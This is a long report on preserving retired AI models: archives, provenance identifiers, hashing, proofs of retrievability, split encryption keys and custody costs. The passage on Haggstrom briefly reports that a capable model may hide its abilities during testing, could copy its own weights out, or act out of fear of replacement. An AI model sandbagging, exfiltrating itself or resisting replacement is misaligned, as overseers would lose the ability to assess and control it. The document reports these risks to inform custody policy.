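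This archival model suits documents better than weights. CCSDS warns that maintaining specialised software over the long term has not proved cost-effective, and that information is at risk when people need such software to understand it. An archive can avoid this problem for test records by saving them as plain text, but it cannot avoid it for weights, because they are meaningless without inference code.

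An archive can also pass the duty of keeping material understandable back to the depositor. CLOCKSS, the dark archive of journals, makes publishers responsible for ensuring that readers can understand their articles without the authors' help, according to its *Mandatory Responsibilities*. This works for articles because a reader in fifty years will probably still understand the English. If an AI archive copied the clause, the duty would fall on a developer that might close long before anyone tried to run the model.

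### What certification checks

CoreTrustSeal is the usual basic certificate for data repositories. Its 2026–2028 requirements are all mandatory and carry equal weight. An applicant describes how it meets each one and rates its own progress. Two reviewers then compare those ratings with the applicant's evidence, as CoreTrustSeal's *Best Practice for Reviewers* (2026) explains. They also check that the applicant actively preserves files rather than merely storing them.

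In its 2020–2022 requirements, CoreTrustSeal asked repositories for evidence such as a continuity plan, fixity checks, a log of changes to the data and a procedure for removing items. It also asked about funding, ideally for the next three to five years. No auditor visited the site. A repository could pass while still implementing some requirements, and reviewers in 2026 still accept this if the repository has a plan to finish.

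The certificate therefore shows that an archive has sensible procedures and let outsiders read them, but not that a particular file is intact, that staff follow the procedures when nobody is checking, or that the archive could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Each certificate lasts three years, so an archive would need about 17 in a row to cover a fifty-year deposit. According to ADP (2025), Slovenia's social science data archive, 263 repositories had earned the certificate by November 2025 but only 133 held a valid one, though some of the rest may have decided not to pay again.

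More demanding certifications exist. *Signpost Certification*, from DANS, the Dutch national centre for research data, points to ISO 16363 and the German nestor seal for trustworthy archives, and to ISO 27001 for information security. A depositor with sensitive files should ask for ISO 27001 as well as an archival certificate. CoreTrustSeal publishes successful applications, and their answers on continuity and funding are worth an hour's reading before any negotiation.

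### Software Heritage and the provenance of code

Software Heritage is the strongest existing example of an archive that helps with training-data provenance. Inria, France's computer science institute, launched the non-profit initiative with UNESCO, and the Inria Foundation hosts it, according to Software Heritage's *Activity Report 2025*. The archive copies publicly available source code from the sites where programmers publish it. By March 2026 it held 28 billion source files from more than 443 million repositories (project folders), according to Software Heritage (2026).

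Every item gets an identifier, called a SWHID, which anyone can compute from the item's contents. A folder's identifier depends on the identifiers of the files inside it, and a project version's identifier depends on those of its folders, so changing one character in a file changes the identifiers of the file, the folders that contain it and the project version. When a project rewrites its history, the archive adds a new snapshot and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, as *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) describes.

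This gives developers a compact way to record the code they trained on. Di Cosmo (2026), in *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons*, argues that they can publish the identifiers instead of sharing petabytes of data. A SWHID for a file has 50 characters, so a list of 200 million files would take about 10 gigabytes. A programmer could check whether a model was trained on her code by computing her file's identifier and searching the list. She would find only exact matches, however, and only if the developer had listed its files honestly.

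The Stack v2, a large dataset of code for training language models, already works this way. Its files come from the archive, and each carries its identifier, its repository's name, its dates and any licences that a scanner detected. But *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) points out that nobody can trace a model's output to its sources if the developer has not disclosed the training data. The public summary that EU law requires from developers does not replace that disclosure, because nobody can search it for a particular file.

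In October 2023 Software Heritage published principles for AI developers who use its archive. Under these principles, developers should release the resulting models under an open licence and publish a record of the archive data used to train them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *CodeCommons Is a New Project for Open Source Coding AIs* (2025). Developers who copy the same code directly from the original websites do not have to agree to the principles.

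The archive's follow-up project, CodeCommons, adds licences, authorship and other context to the code. The French government pays for it, as Software Heritage's *CodeCommons* (2025) explains. Di Cosmo puts the funding at €5 million over 32 months, which would end around September 2027 if the period began with the project's kickoff in January 2025. That is a short funding period for records that courts may want in 2050. The underlying archive is better protected because institutions in Italy and Greece run mirrors, which are full copies under separate management, and Software Heritage has arranged another in Spain.

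Much of the inference code for a model is open source, so a custodian of weights can record a SWHID for each open-source component and rely on Software Heritage for a second copy. The custodian still has to store the compiled programs and any closed-source drivers itself.

### The Internet Archive's lawsuits and break-in

The Internet Archive, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 1996, saves web pages, books, recordings and software and gives the public access to them. Its dated copies of web pages already let anyone compare an AI developer's current safety framework with last year's. But providing such open access has also caused the Archive expensive problems.

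In 2020 four publishers sued the Internet Archive over its lending of scanned books, after it had dropped its waiting lists during the pandemic. An appeals court ruled against the archive in September 2024, and it withdrew more than 500,000 books from lending. Record companies sued the archive in 2023 over its digitised 78-rpm records and initially sought up to $412 million, more than ten times its annual income. They settled in September 2025 on undisclosed terms.

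Both suits were about giving copies to the public. The archive could keep scanning books for preservation after it lost the first suit. A collection of training data that stays closed therefore carries less legal risk than one anyone can download, although making the copies may still need permission or a legal exception.

An archive that lends books and also stores AI records is liable for both with the same assets. If a court awards ruinous damages over the books, the AI records lose their custodian, even though nobody complained about them. A depositor can reduce this risk by having the archive hold the files in a separate charitable trust with its own money, which the archive's creditors normally could not claim.

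In October 2024 attackers stole the details of 31 million Internet Archive user accounts, and a flood of traffic took the site offline for days. The archive reported that its collections were safe. That was a good outcome for public web pages, because copying a file that everyone can already read does no harm. In a similar break-in at an archive of secret model weights, attackers could do harm by copying the files, even if they left the originals intact.

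### How the tobacco companies' records became public

A company's most damaging safety records can end up in an archive through a leak, as some of the tobacco documents did. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The university's library added them to its collection. The company sued to get them back, but the courts refused, and the library published the pages online in 1995. A lone researcher might have given in without the legal support that the university gave the library.

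Most of the documents came through litigation. American states sued the companies over the cost of treating smokers, and their lawyers used discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant records. Under the 1998 settlement with 46 states, the companies had to put the documents they had handed over on public websites and pay to keep them there until 2010. A judge in a federal racketeering case later extended the requirement to 2021.

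UCSF opened a permanent online library of the documents in 2002, with money from a foundation that the settlement had created. It now holds more than 14 million documents, which historians, regulators and other litigants have used to show what the companies knew about smoking and when. Because the library had its own copies, it did not matter much that the companies' duty expired.

Access was worse where a company kept control. British American Tobacco ran a depository in Guildford, England, under a separate settlement with Minnesota. Researchers there had limited hours and waited months for photocopies. Three institutions, including UCSF, eventually copied the collection and put it online.

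The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco could ask for similar terms. A useful settlement would require the company to send its evaluation records, with prompts and settings, directly to a named library and to pay for their upkeep in advance. This approach has worked again since the tobacco cases. UCSF and Johns Hopkins University run an archive of opioid industry documents that came largely from lawsuits.

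Settlements are a limited source of archives. They usually come years after the harm, reach only the companies that someone sued, and cannot recover files that a company deleted before it had to preserve them. The tobacco companies also withheld documents that they classed as confidential legal advice. Most companies prefer to settle in secret, so plaintiffs who want the documents published have to accept less money, which state attorneys general can afford more easily than a bereaved family can.

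### Papers with Code

Papers with Code, launched in 2018, was for several years the main public index of AI test results. It linked research papers to their code and ranked models by their scores on each test. Facebook's AI division took over the site in 2019 and promised to keep it a "neutral, open and free resource" (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026, *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*). Facebook's parent company, Meta, shut the site in July 2025.

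Papers with Code closed without notice on 24 or 25 July, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) by Codesota, a site that hopes to succeed it. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a user named Arnaud wrote that he, too, had received no warning and could no longer find datasets he had uploaded for a 2019 research competition.

López-Moreno and colleagues describe the loss as not fully recoverable, and list benchmark tables and links between papers and code among what was lost. They are too pessimistic about those two items, because volunteers saved the site's public data files from the end of July. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* contains about 300,000 links between papers and code, 576,000 paper abstracts and the evaluation tables. The working site is gone, along with anything that was never in the public files, apparently including Arnaud's datasets.

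The rescue worked because Papers with Code had regularly published its data in a form that anyone could copy. A depositor should ask a company-run store for the same kind of regular, copyable export, and should download it every year to check that it is complete.

Hugging Face offered to continue Papers with Code, but according to López-Moreno and colleagues, it accepts results only for models that are publicly available on its own platform and work with its testing tools. This would exclude results for closed models such as GPT-4o, which Papers with Code could list.

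A perfect copy of Papers with Code would not be an evaluation record, because the site mostly stored scores and links. The prompts, settings and outputs, if they survived, were in the linked papers and code. Public code may also be becoming less common. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five large machine-learning and computer-vision conferences it covered.

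### Hugging Face, where the open weights are

Hugging Face hosts more than two million AI models, and most developers of open-weight models publish there. It is very good at distribution. Uploading is free, each version has a hash, and popular models spread quickly to thousands of other computers. But it is a private company, and uploaders can delete their models or make them private.

In August 2024 Runway, one of the companies behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, removed its repositories from Hugging Face. They included Stable Diffusion 1.5, which many programs downloaded automatically by name, and those programs stopped working. Other users had copies and uploaded them again. A less popular model might have been lost, and even for a popular one, a researcher needs the original hash to be sure that a stranger's copy is the same model.

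The company can also block a model on its own judgment. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful forum posts. That was defensible for a public website, but an archive would have closed the model to the public and kept it for researchers who study hate speech, under rules written in advance.

Zacchiroli (2026), a co-founder of Software Heritage, cites Gitorious, Google Code and Bitbucket as code-hosting sites where business decisions led to losses. Programmers had treated those sites as permanent too. Software Heritage copied much of the threatened code, but no archive of comparable scope exists for open weights.

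An uploader can make a model harder to delete by asking Hugging Face for a DOI, a permanent identifier like those journals give to articles. The company then disables deletion, so the uploader has to ask its staff to remove the model. This guards against hasty deletion by the uploader, but not against the company closing, being sold or changing its policy. A university that depends on an open model should download the weights, tokenizer, configuration and licence, record their hashes, and deposit the set in its own archive on the day it starts using the model.

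### Which assets an archive can hold well

Evaluation records suit archives best because they are mostly text and people can read them without special software. An archive can seal the few sensitive parts, as it would seal an adoption file, and open the rest. But the records are hard to get, because apart from leaks and court orders, they come only from developers who choose to give them.

Provenance is nearly as good a fit, provided the archive takes the documentation and not all of the underlying data. Lists of sources, licences and file identifiers are small and mostly low-risk. If an archive accepts the data themselves, it needs legal expertise as much as storage.

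Size rarely prevents an archive from storing data, even model weights. Gray and colleagues reported in 2011 that a gravitational-wave observatory was expected to produce about a petabyte a year, so 60 terabytes of model snapshots would equal about three weeks of its output. Open weights are therefore easy to store, but keeping them runnable takes regular work by skilled staff.

Restricted weights are much harder for an independent archive to keep. The OAIS model does not forbid secrecy. ISO explains that "open" refers to how the standard was developed, not to unrestricted access, so an archive could define its designated community as ten approved laboratories. The difficulty comes from archives' usual practices, each of which could help an intruder. Archives earn trust by publishing their procedures and storage arrangements, share staff and software with other institutions, and judge themselves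 by how many people use their collections.

Archives also protect files by making more copies, but each copy of a secret file is another place to steal it from. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of copying the weights from any one site. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one theft is 26% with one site and 60% with three. Adding a mirror therefore reduces the risk of losing secret weights but increases the risk of theft, which isn't a concern for a public archive.

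An archive without vetted staff, isolated computers and a security budget should decline weights that a hostile government might want, but it could still hold their hashes and test records. Ordinary restricted storage is probably enough for an old model that public models have surpassed.

### When an archive refuses access or discards a file

A depositor can sue an archive that breaks the deposit agreement, but a developer may want its old test results to disappear, and a bankrupt developer can't object. A researcher whom the archive turns away generally isn't a party to the agreement and so can't sue under it. If the archive is a charity, a regulator can intervene, but seldom does so over a single file. CoreTrustSeal's reviewers could refuse to renew the archive's certificate, but they rely largely on evidence from the archive and might never learn that it discarded a file.

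Archives sometimes discard things for reasons they consider sound. In 1999 the British Library disposed of long runs of American newspapers because it had them on microfilm. The novelist Nicholson Baker, who thought the film a poor substitute for the originals, raised money to buy many of the volumes, which later went to Duke University. Similarly, an archive might convert a model to a newer format and delete the original weights, even though conversion can change the model's results. CCSDS recommends keeping both versions where possible.

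CCSDS also advises archives to record what they delete, why, and who decided. The agreement should require the archive to publish that log and a list of its holdings, so that outsiders can notice when an entry disappears. CLOCKSS goes further by using software that has no function for deleting content. It also keeps copies at 12 libraries, so nobody at CLOCKSS could remove an article without being noticed.

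Refusals of access need a different remedy, because an archive can block a researcher for years without deleting anything. The agreement can set a deadline for answering requests, require written reasons, and send appeals to a panel that neither the archive nor the developer appoints. It can also name two or three universities that may enforce these terms themselves. English law has allowed this since 1999 for third parties that a contract expressly names, and American courts recognise a similar right if the contract makes clear that the parties intended it. The agreement should also require the archive to give those universities a year's notice before discarding anything and to offer them the files.

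## Proving that the files are intact and secure

A catalogue can still list a model years after somebody has deleted its files or a failing drive has ruined them. A custodian therefore needs regular checks to catch damage early, and a way to show outsiders that the files still exist. If the files are secret, the custodian also needs to encrypt them, but no encryption method is certain to stay secure for fifty years.

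### Routine care from deposit onward

The custodian has five technical duties, in this order:

1. Hash the files at deposit. The depositor computes a hash of every file before sending it, and the custodian computes the hashes again on arrival. Matching hashes show that the files arrived unchanged. Both sides sign and date the list and give a copy to an outside institution.
2. Keep at least three copies in separate places, with different staff and storage software. One copy should be on drives with no network connection, where ransomware can't reach it.
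3. Check fixity on a schedule, by reading every copy in full and comparing its hashes with the list.
4. Repair any damage by replacing the bad copy with a good one, after checking the good one's hash. The custodian should also log the repair and look for the cause, since a failing drive will damage other files too.
5. Test that the model still runs, by loading it and comparing its answers with answers saved at deposit.

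An ordinary hard drive reads about 200 megabytes a second, so a full check of a two-terabyte snapshot takes about three hours. Regular repair helps for the same reason that replacing failed custodians does. If each of three copies has an independent 2% chance of damage each year, the chance of losing all three within thirty years is 9% without checks or repairs, but only about 1 in 4,000 if someone checks and repairs them every year.

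Hashing methods can also become insecure over time. Researchers made two different files with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and others did so with SHA-1, its widely used successor, in 2017. A dishonest depositor could use such a flaw to prepare a real model and a worthless file with identical hashes, then swap them. The list should therefore give two hashes per file, from methods with different designs, such as SHA-256 and SHA3-256. The custodian should add a hash from a newer method while it still trusts the old ones, because a new hash proves little if someone could already have swapped the file.

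A good test run compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word on a few hundred prompts, within a tolerance that the two sides agree on at deposit. Requiring identical answers would be too strict, because rounding differences on new hardware can change an occasional word.

### Showing outsiders that a file still exists

When a custodian checks its own copies, everyone else has to trust its report. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues note in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that a storage company might hide an accident to protect its reputation, or discard files that nobody reads and sell the space again. An outsider could check the files by downloading them, but for secret weights that would create another copy that could be stolen.

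A proof of retrievability avoids the download. It is a short answer that a custodian can compute only if it still has the file. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, begin with a simple version:

1. Before the deposit, the checker picks a secret random key, computes a hash from the key and the whole file together, and keeps both.
2. Years later, the checker sends the key to the custodian.
3. The custodian computes the hash from the key and its stored file, and sends back the result.
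4. The checker compares the result with the hash it kept.

The custodian cannot prepare the answer in advance because it does not know the key. The answer is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing useful about the weights. Each key works only once, so the checker has to prepare one for each check it plans to make.

Juels and Kaliski consider this version too demanding, since the checker must store a hash for every check and the custodian must read the entire file each time. That objection is fair for a company storing millions of files but weak for a custodian of old models. Fifty yearly checks would need about three kilobytes of keys and hashes, and the custodian would take three hours to read the file for each check. The method is also easy to explain to a judge. Its main weakness is that a custodian that saw the list of keys and hashes could save all the answers and delete the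 file.

More elaborate versions allow frequent checks. Juels and Kaliski's main scheme encrypts the file and hides random check blocks in it that look like all the others. The checker asks for the blocks at certain positions, and a custodian that has thrown away much of the file will be missing some of them. The stored file grows by about 15%, so two terabytes become 2.3.

Ateniese and colleagues instead attach a small mathematical tag to each block of a file. The custodian combines the requested blocks and tags into one short answer, and the checker can repeat the test as often as it likes. In one variant anybody can verify the answer, so a university or a journalist could check on a custodian without the custodian's help in setting up the test.

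### What a sample of blocks can detect

These versions are fast because they test only a random sample of the file's blocks. If 1% of the blocks are missing, a random block has a 99% chance of being intact. The chance that 460 random blocks are all intact is 0.99<sup>460</sup>, or just under 1%, so the check has a 99% chance of detecting the loss. In general, a sample of n blocks detects the loss of a share p of the blocks with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

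The size of the file hardly matters compared with the share of blocks lost. Ateniese and colleagues use 10,000 blocks as their example, but the result is the same for a two-terabyte snapshot cut into two million one-megabyte blocks. The custodian would read 460 megabytes of it, which takes seconds.

| Share of blocks lost | Chance that 460 random blocks reveal it | Random blocks needed for a 99% chance |
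|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 44 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 37% | About 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 4.5% | About 46,000 |

Repeating the check makes it more likely to find missing blocks. If 0.1% of the blocks are missing, ten monthly checks, each of 460 fresh random blocks, have a combined 99% chance of finding the loss. But sampling will almost never find a single bad block among two million, and one changed bit can make an encrypted file unreadable.

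Error-correcting codes close this gap by adding redundant data from which the custodian can rebuild small losses. If a code can rebuild any lost 1% of the blocks, a loss below 1% does no lasting harm, and a check of 460 blocks will probably catch a larger one. In tests by Ateniese and colleagues, adding a code improved the guarantee from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

As Juels and Kaliski point out, a proof can detect a loss but not prevent one, and a custodian that passes the test can still refuse to hand over the file. A valid proof also doesn't show how many copies exist. A custodian paid to keep three could keep one and use it to pass every test. The depositor can prevent this by encrypting each copy with a different key and keeping the keys elsewhere. The custodian then holds three different files and can't make one from another.

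### Proof of retention and the worthless file

A 2026 proposal for "proof of retention" would apply these methods to developers. After archiving a model, a developer would enter the file's fingerprint in a public register and regularly post a proof that it still held the matching file. Anyone could use the proofs to check a promise like Anthropic's to preserve its weights, without creating another copy that could be stolen. The proposal estimates that storage would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy, well under 0.1% of the cost of training the model.

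The proofs would show only that the developer still had whatever it registered. A developer could register two terabytes of zeros, delete the real model and post valid proofs for decades. The proposal therefore relies on an outside auditor to certify that the fingerprint belongs to the real model.

The most reliable time to record a model's hash is the day of release. An auditor can watch staff hash the files on the machines that serve customers, then sign a statement giving the model's name, the date and the hash. The hash should cover the tokenizer, configuration and inference code as well as the weights.

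An auditor can later load the archived file, send the same prompts to it and to the public service, and compare the answers. This works only while the model is in service, and the developer would have to switch off any filters and routing to other models. GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT, so an auditor checking an archived copy of it would have to rely mostly on conversations that users and researchers saved.

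*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a statistical test that could help in such cases. The test, by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues, checks whether one model derives from another by measuring whether the order of the first model's training examples correlates with the probabilities the second model gives them. An auditor needs only part of the training order, which is a good reason to keep that order in the provenance record. But the test still works after someone has modified the model, so a pass shows that the models share a common origin, not that they are identical. It might not distinguish the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 from the version before it. Only a hash recorded at the time could do that reliably.

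### What the new audits could certify

Illinois will require audits of this kind of company, though for a different purpose. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. DLA Piper (2026) considers the audits the act's most notable feature, since the act's transparency rules are very similar to California's and New York's.

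The auditor has to check whether the developer follows the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Those rules don't require anyone to keep weights or record a hash, but they do require a developer to comply with its own published framework. If a developer committed in its framework to registering hashes, an auditor would check every year whether it had done so.

The developer may forbid auditors to copy files or take notes, and may require them to work on its premises. Certification is still possible, because a SHA-256 hash is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the model. The audit contract should allow the auditor to take the hash away and publish it. The hash should appear in the public version of the report, because the act gives state officials access only to a redacted copy. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed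 plus five years, and an outside archive should keep the public version for longer.

Two of the act's terms are worth copying in any custody audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

The federal timetable starts earlier but is weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

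The announced controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, not to preserve them. But the companies have to write instructions for their new auditors anyway, and could ask them to hash every model in service. That would produce certified fingerprints of models that the companies may retire before the Illinois audits begin.

### Splitting the key among several holders

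Encryption makes a stolen copy of the weights useless without the key, a long random number. It also means that whoever holds the key controls the model. A single holder could lose the key, sell it or hand it over under pressure.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that can split a key into five shares so that any three recover it and any two reveal nothing about it. It works because three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through two.

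A key of 7 can be hidden in the curve y = 7 + 2x + 3x<sup>2</sup>, where 2 and 3 are random numbers and the key is the value at x = 0. The five holders each receive one value, for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and these values are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three holders can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7, and a similar formula works for any other three. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two holders together learn nothing about the key.

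Splitting a key protects against both loss and theft, whereas keeping extra copies of the whole key protects only against loss. The table assumes that, over some period, each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing what it holds and a 5% chance of a thief copying it.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Three holders with the whole key each | 0.01% | 14% |
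| Five holders, any three of whom can open the files | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The arrangement is weakest when three holders combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on one computer and anybody who copies it no longer needs the holders. They should do this on an isolated machine with witnesses present, then re-encrypt the files with a new key. They also have to issue new shares whenever a holder closes or leaves, because three former holders could otherwise open any copy that still used the old key.

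A custodian without the key can still hash the encrypted files, repair them and answer proofs of retrievability, but it can't test that the model runs. Each test run of secret weights therefore requires reassembling the key, which is a reason to hold such tests every few years rather than every few months.

### Why encryption and signatures need renewal

A digital signature shows who approved a record, such as a list of hashes, and that nobody has changed it since. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as an experimental signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate to become a US standard. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK that researchers had found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model.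 HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The attack roughly halved the size of the mathematical problem that an attacker has to solve to find the signer's secret key. The work grows exponentially with that size, so if finding the key used to take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, it would now take about 2<sup>64</sup>, or 18 billion billion times fewer.

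No production system depended on HAWK, and candidate standards are reviewed to find such flaws. But a custodian that had signed its only list of hashes with HAWK would have lost its best evidence that the list was genuine. It is safer to sign the list with two schemes based on different mathematics, and to sign it again with a newer scheme before an old one fails. Keeping dated copies of the list at several outside institutions is safer still, because they remain good evidence even if every signature fails.

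Renewal does less to keep files secret. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt once they are able to. A custodian can re-encrypt its own copies, but not a copy stolen ten years earlier. The encryption it first chooses must therefore stay secure for as long as the weights would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

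Recent discoveries make such forecasts harder. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods. They said the US standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected, and that they would move their own systems to these newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

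Anthropic had also found a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind several of those standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack does not break them. A panel of outside cryptographers agreed that it was far from practical but expected others to improve it. Their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) recommends using the highest security level available, combining methods based on different mathematics, and building systems that can switch methods quickly.

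Custodians can avoid part of the quantum threat by encrypting the stored files with AES-256, a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and delivering the key shares by hand. They then don't need public-key methods, which let strangers agree on a key over a network and are the main methods quantum computers threaten. Anthropic's July work included an attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one.

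When a cipher begins to look weak, the custodian can add a new layer of encryption without decrypting the files. A thief who takes the re-encrypted copy must break both layers, but the holders must keep both keys, since losing either would make the weights unreadable. The custodian should record new hashes after each change and keep the hash of the original, unencrypted file, so that a later user can confirm that the decrypted file matches it.

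A review every five years, and after any major announcement, seems reasonable. Matishak and Martin report that the US government's most important systems must use quantum-resistant methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. A custodian of secret weights should move at least as quickly.

### Whether to keep a dangerous model at all

Haggstrom argues that for some models even excellent security would not be enough. He says that tests before release cannot rule out dangerous abilities, partly because a capable model may hide what it can do. People have kept finding new abilities in models for months after release. A developer could therefore discover late that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself, and would then have to shut it down quickly. If the developer kept the weights, a thief could steal them, or the model or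 another AI could copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that keeping the weights may be reckless when the danger is severe enough, and that a company that can foresee such a case should not promise to preserve every model.

He accepts that the reasons for preservation add up to a considerable case, but he rejects one of them. If a developer has to keep old models so that new ones won't become dangerous out of fear of replacement, he thinks it should not have released those models.

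Storing the weights offline removes part of the danger, because a file on a disconnected drive is not running and cannot copy itself. Someone could still steal the weights or later decide to run the model. Three replies to Haggstrom propose ways to reduce those risks without giving up preservation altogether.

The custodian could reduce the risk of theft by keeping fewer copies. At a 1% yearly risk per site, cutting three sites to one reduces the thirty-year risk from 60% to 26%. That is still far too high for a weapon, and a single fire could then destroy the only copy. Encryption with a split key gives more protection. If thieves also had a 1% chance of obtaining three key shares over the same thirty years, and the two thefts were independent, the chance that they could use a copy stolen from the single site would be about 0.3%. Two encrypted copies at guarded sites are probably a better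 compromise than one copy or three.

Another reply is sealed storage. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model in an offline, maximum-security facility where safety researchers could study it for a limited time, perhaps until a set date for permanent deletion. This research could be valuable because the model itself is the best available evidence of how it became dangerous. Sealing makes routine care harder but still possible. Staff can carry a key for a proof of retrievability into the vault on paper and carry the answer out the same way.

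An expiry date is only useful if the parties keep to it, and governments have been postponing the destruction of the last smallpox stocks since 1999. The agreement should therefore require the custodian to destroy the weights on the agreed date unless the responsible body votes openly to keep them for another fixed period. A split key makes this easier, because once three of the five holders have destroyed their shares, the other two cannot decrypt any copy, even a forgotten one. The custodian should still destroy the drives, in case somebody kept the whole key after an earlier use or the cipher is later broken.

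The depositor and the holders can agree at deposit who may order early destruction of the weights and on what evidence. A sensible rule would require two independent teams to confirm that the model has the dangerous ability, and a panel without links to the developer to make the decision. The developer should not decide alone, because it could call a model dangerous to get rid of evidence. Any court that has ordered the company to preserve the files would also have to consent. In an emergency, holders could seal the weights at once and wait to destroy them until the panel has met.

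Destroying weights works only if they have never become public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can reliably prevent people from using and sharing copies that already exist. OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update in 2025, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open model that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

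Open models also catch up with closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that they trail the best closed models by a year or less. If an open model soon has the same dangerous ability, destroying the old closed weights will have given little more protection than sealing them for a few years. This argument fails if developers keep that ability out of open models, for example by leaving weapons research out of the training data. The old closed model could then remain uniquely dangerous for decades.

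Haggstrom is right to object to an unconditional promise to preserve models, but his argument does not justify deleting ordinary retired ones. A developer can promise to preserve every model except those it destroys under a published rule, and can keep the few dangerous ones sealed, with destruction as the default.

### What should survive if the weights do not

Nobody can prove mathematically that they no longer have a file. A proof of retrievability shows that someone has a file, but a developer that claims to have deleted a model could still have another copy. The evidence for destruction has to come from people and records, so independent witnesses should compare the log of every copy made with the drives and key shares they see destroyed.

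The custodian should keep the following after the weights are gone:

- the hashes of the weights and the auditor's certificate that ties them to the deployed model, so that investigators can recognise a stolen copy if one appears;
- the evaluation record, including the tests that revealed the danger, with any hazardous outputs sealed;
- the training-data provenance, so that researchers can look for what gave the model its dangerous ability;
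- the decision to destroy, with the evidence, the votes and any dissent;
- the log of copies and the witnesses' signed statements.

A complete training recipe needs as much protection as the weights. A wealthy group might use it to train a model with similar abilities, although nobody could use it to recreate exactly the same weights. Large collections of the model's answers carry a related risk, because a developer can train a new model to imitate them.

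Investigators cannot run new tests on a model after it is destroyed, so the panel should first give outside researchers and the parties to any lawsuit a fixed period to propose tests. Staff at the sealed site could run those tests and save the prompts, settings and outputs. If the danger is too urgent to allow this, the panel should state in its decision which questions can no longer be answered.

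## Paying for custody and planning the handover

Storing three copies of a retired model costs less than $100 a year, but looking after them properly costs many thousands of dollars a year, mostly for staff time. A custodian therefore needs an income that can outlast the developer, and a plan for handing over the files if that income stops.

### What custody costs beyond storage

Advocates of proof of retention estimate that redundant storage for one model costs about $10,000 over thirty years. This estimate can be checked against prices in *Archival Storage* (2025), a talk by LOCKSS co-founder David Rosenthal. Storing a petabyte for a year cost $10,900 with Amazon's archive service, $13,200 with Google's and $22,000 with Microsoft's. At those rates, keeping one copy of a two-terabyte snapshot with each company costs $92 a year, or about $2,800 over thirty years.

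Customers often pay more than the list price. Rosenthal's notes on the *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026) describe a survey by Wasabi, a storage company, in which about half the organisations had gone over budget because fees roughly doubled what they paid. Doubling the estimate gives about $5,500, so $10,000 is a reasonable allowance for storage alone.

Money set aside for storage may not cover the hash checks. Downloading all three copies costs about $600, so a custodian that did this every year for thirty years would spend $18,000, compared with $2,800 for storing the files. Computing the hashes on the storage company's own machines avoids the network charges. The custodian could also keep the copies on its own drives. If it replaced them every five years, as data centres usually do, it would need 18 drives in thirty years.

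The other costs are larger. The table gives a plausible yearly budget for keeping three copies each of ten non-secret snapshots. The storage figure is based on the prices above, plus an allowance for fees. The other figures are assumptions that a depositor should replace with real quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 60 terabytes | $2,000 |
| Staff | A tenth of one engineer's time, at $120,000 a year | $12,000 |
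| Outside audit | One short visit | $3,000 |
| Test run | 32 rented accelerator chips for two days, every three years | $1,000 |
| Legal advice and insurance | Routine requests only | $2,000 |
| Total | | $20,000 |

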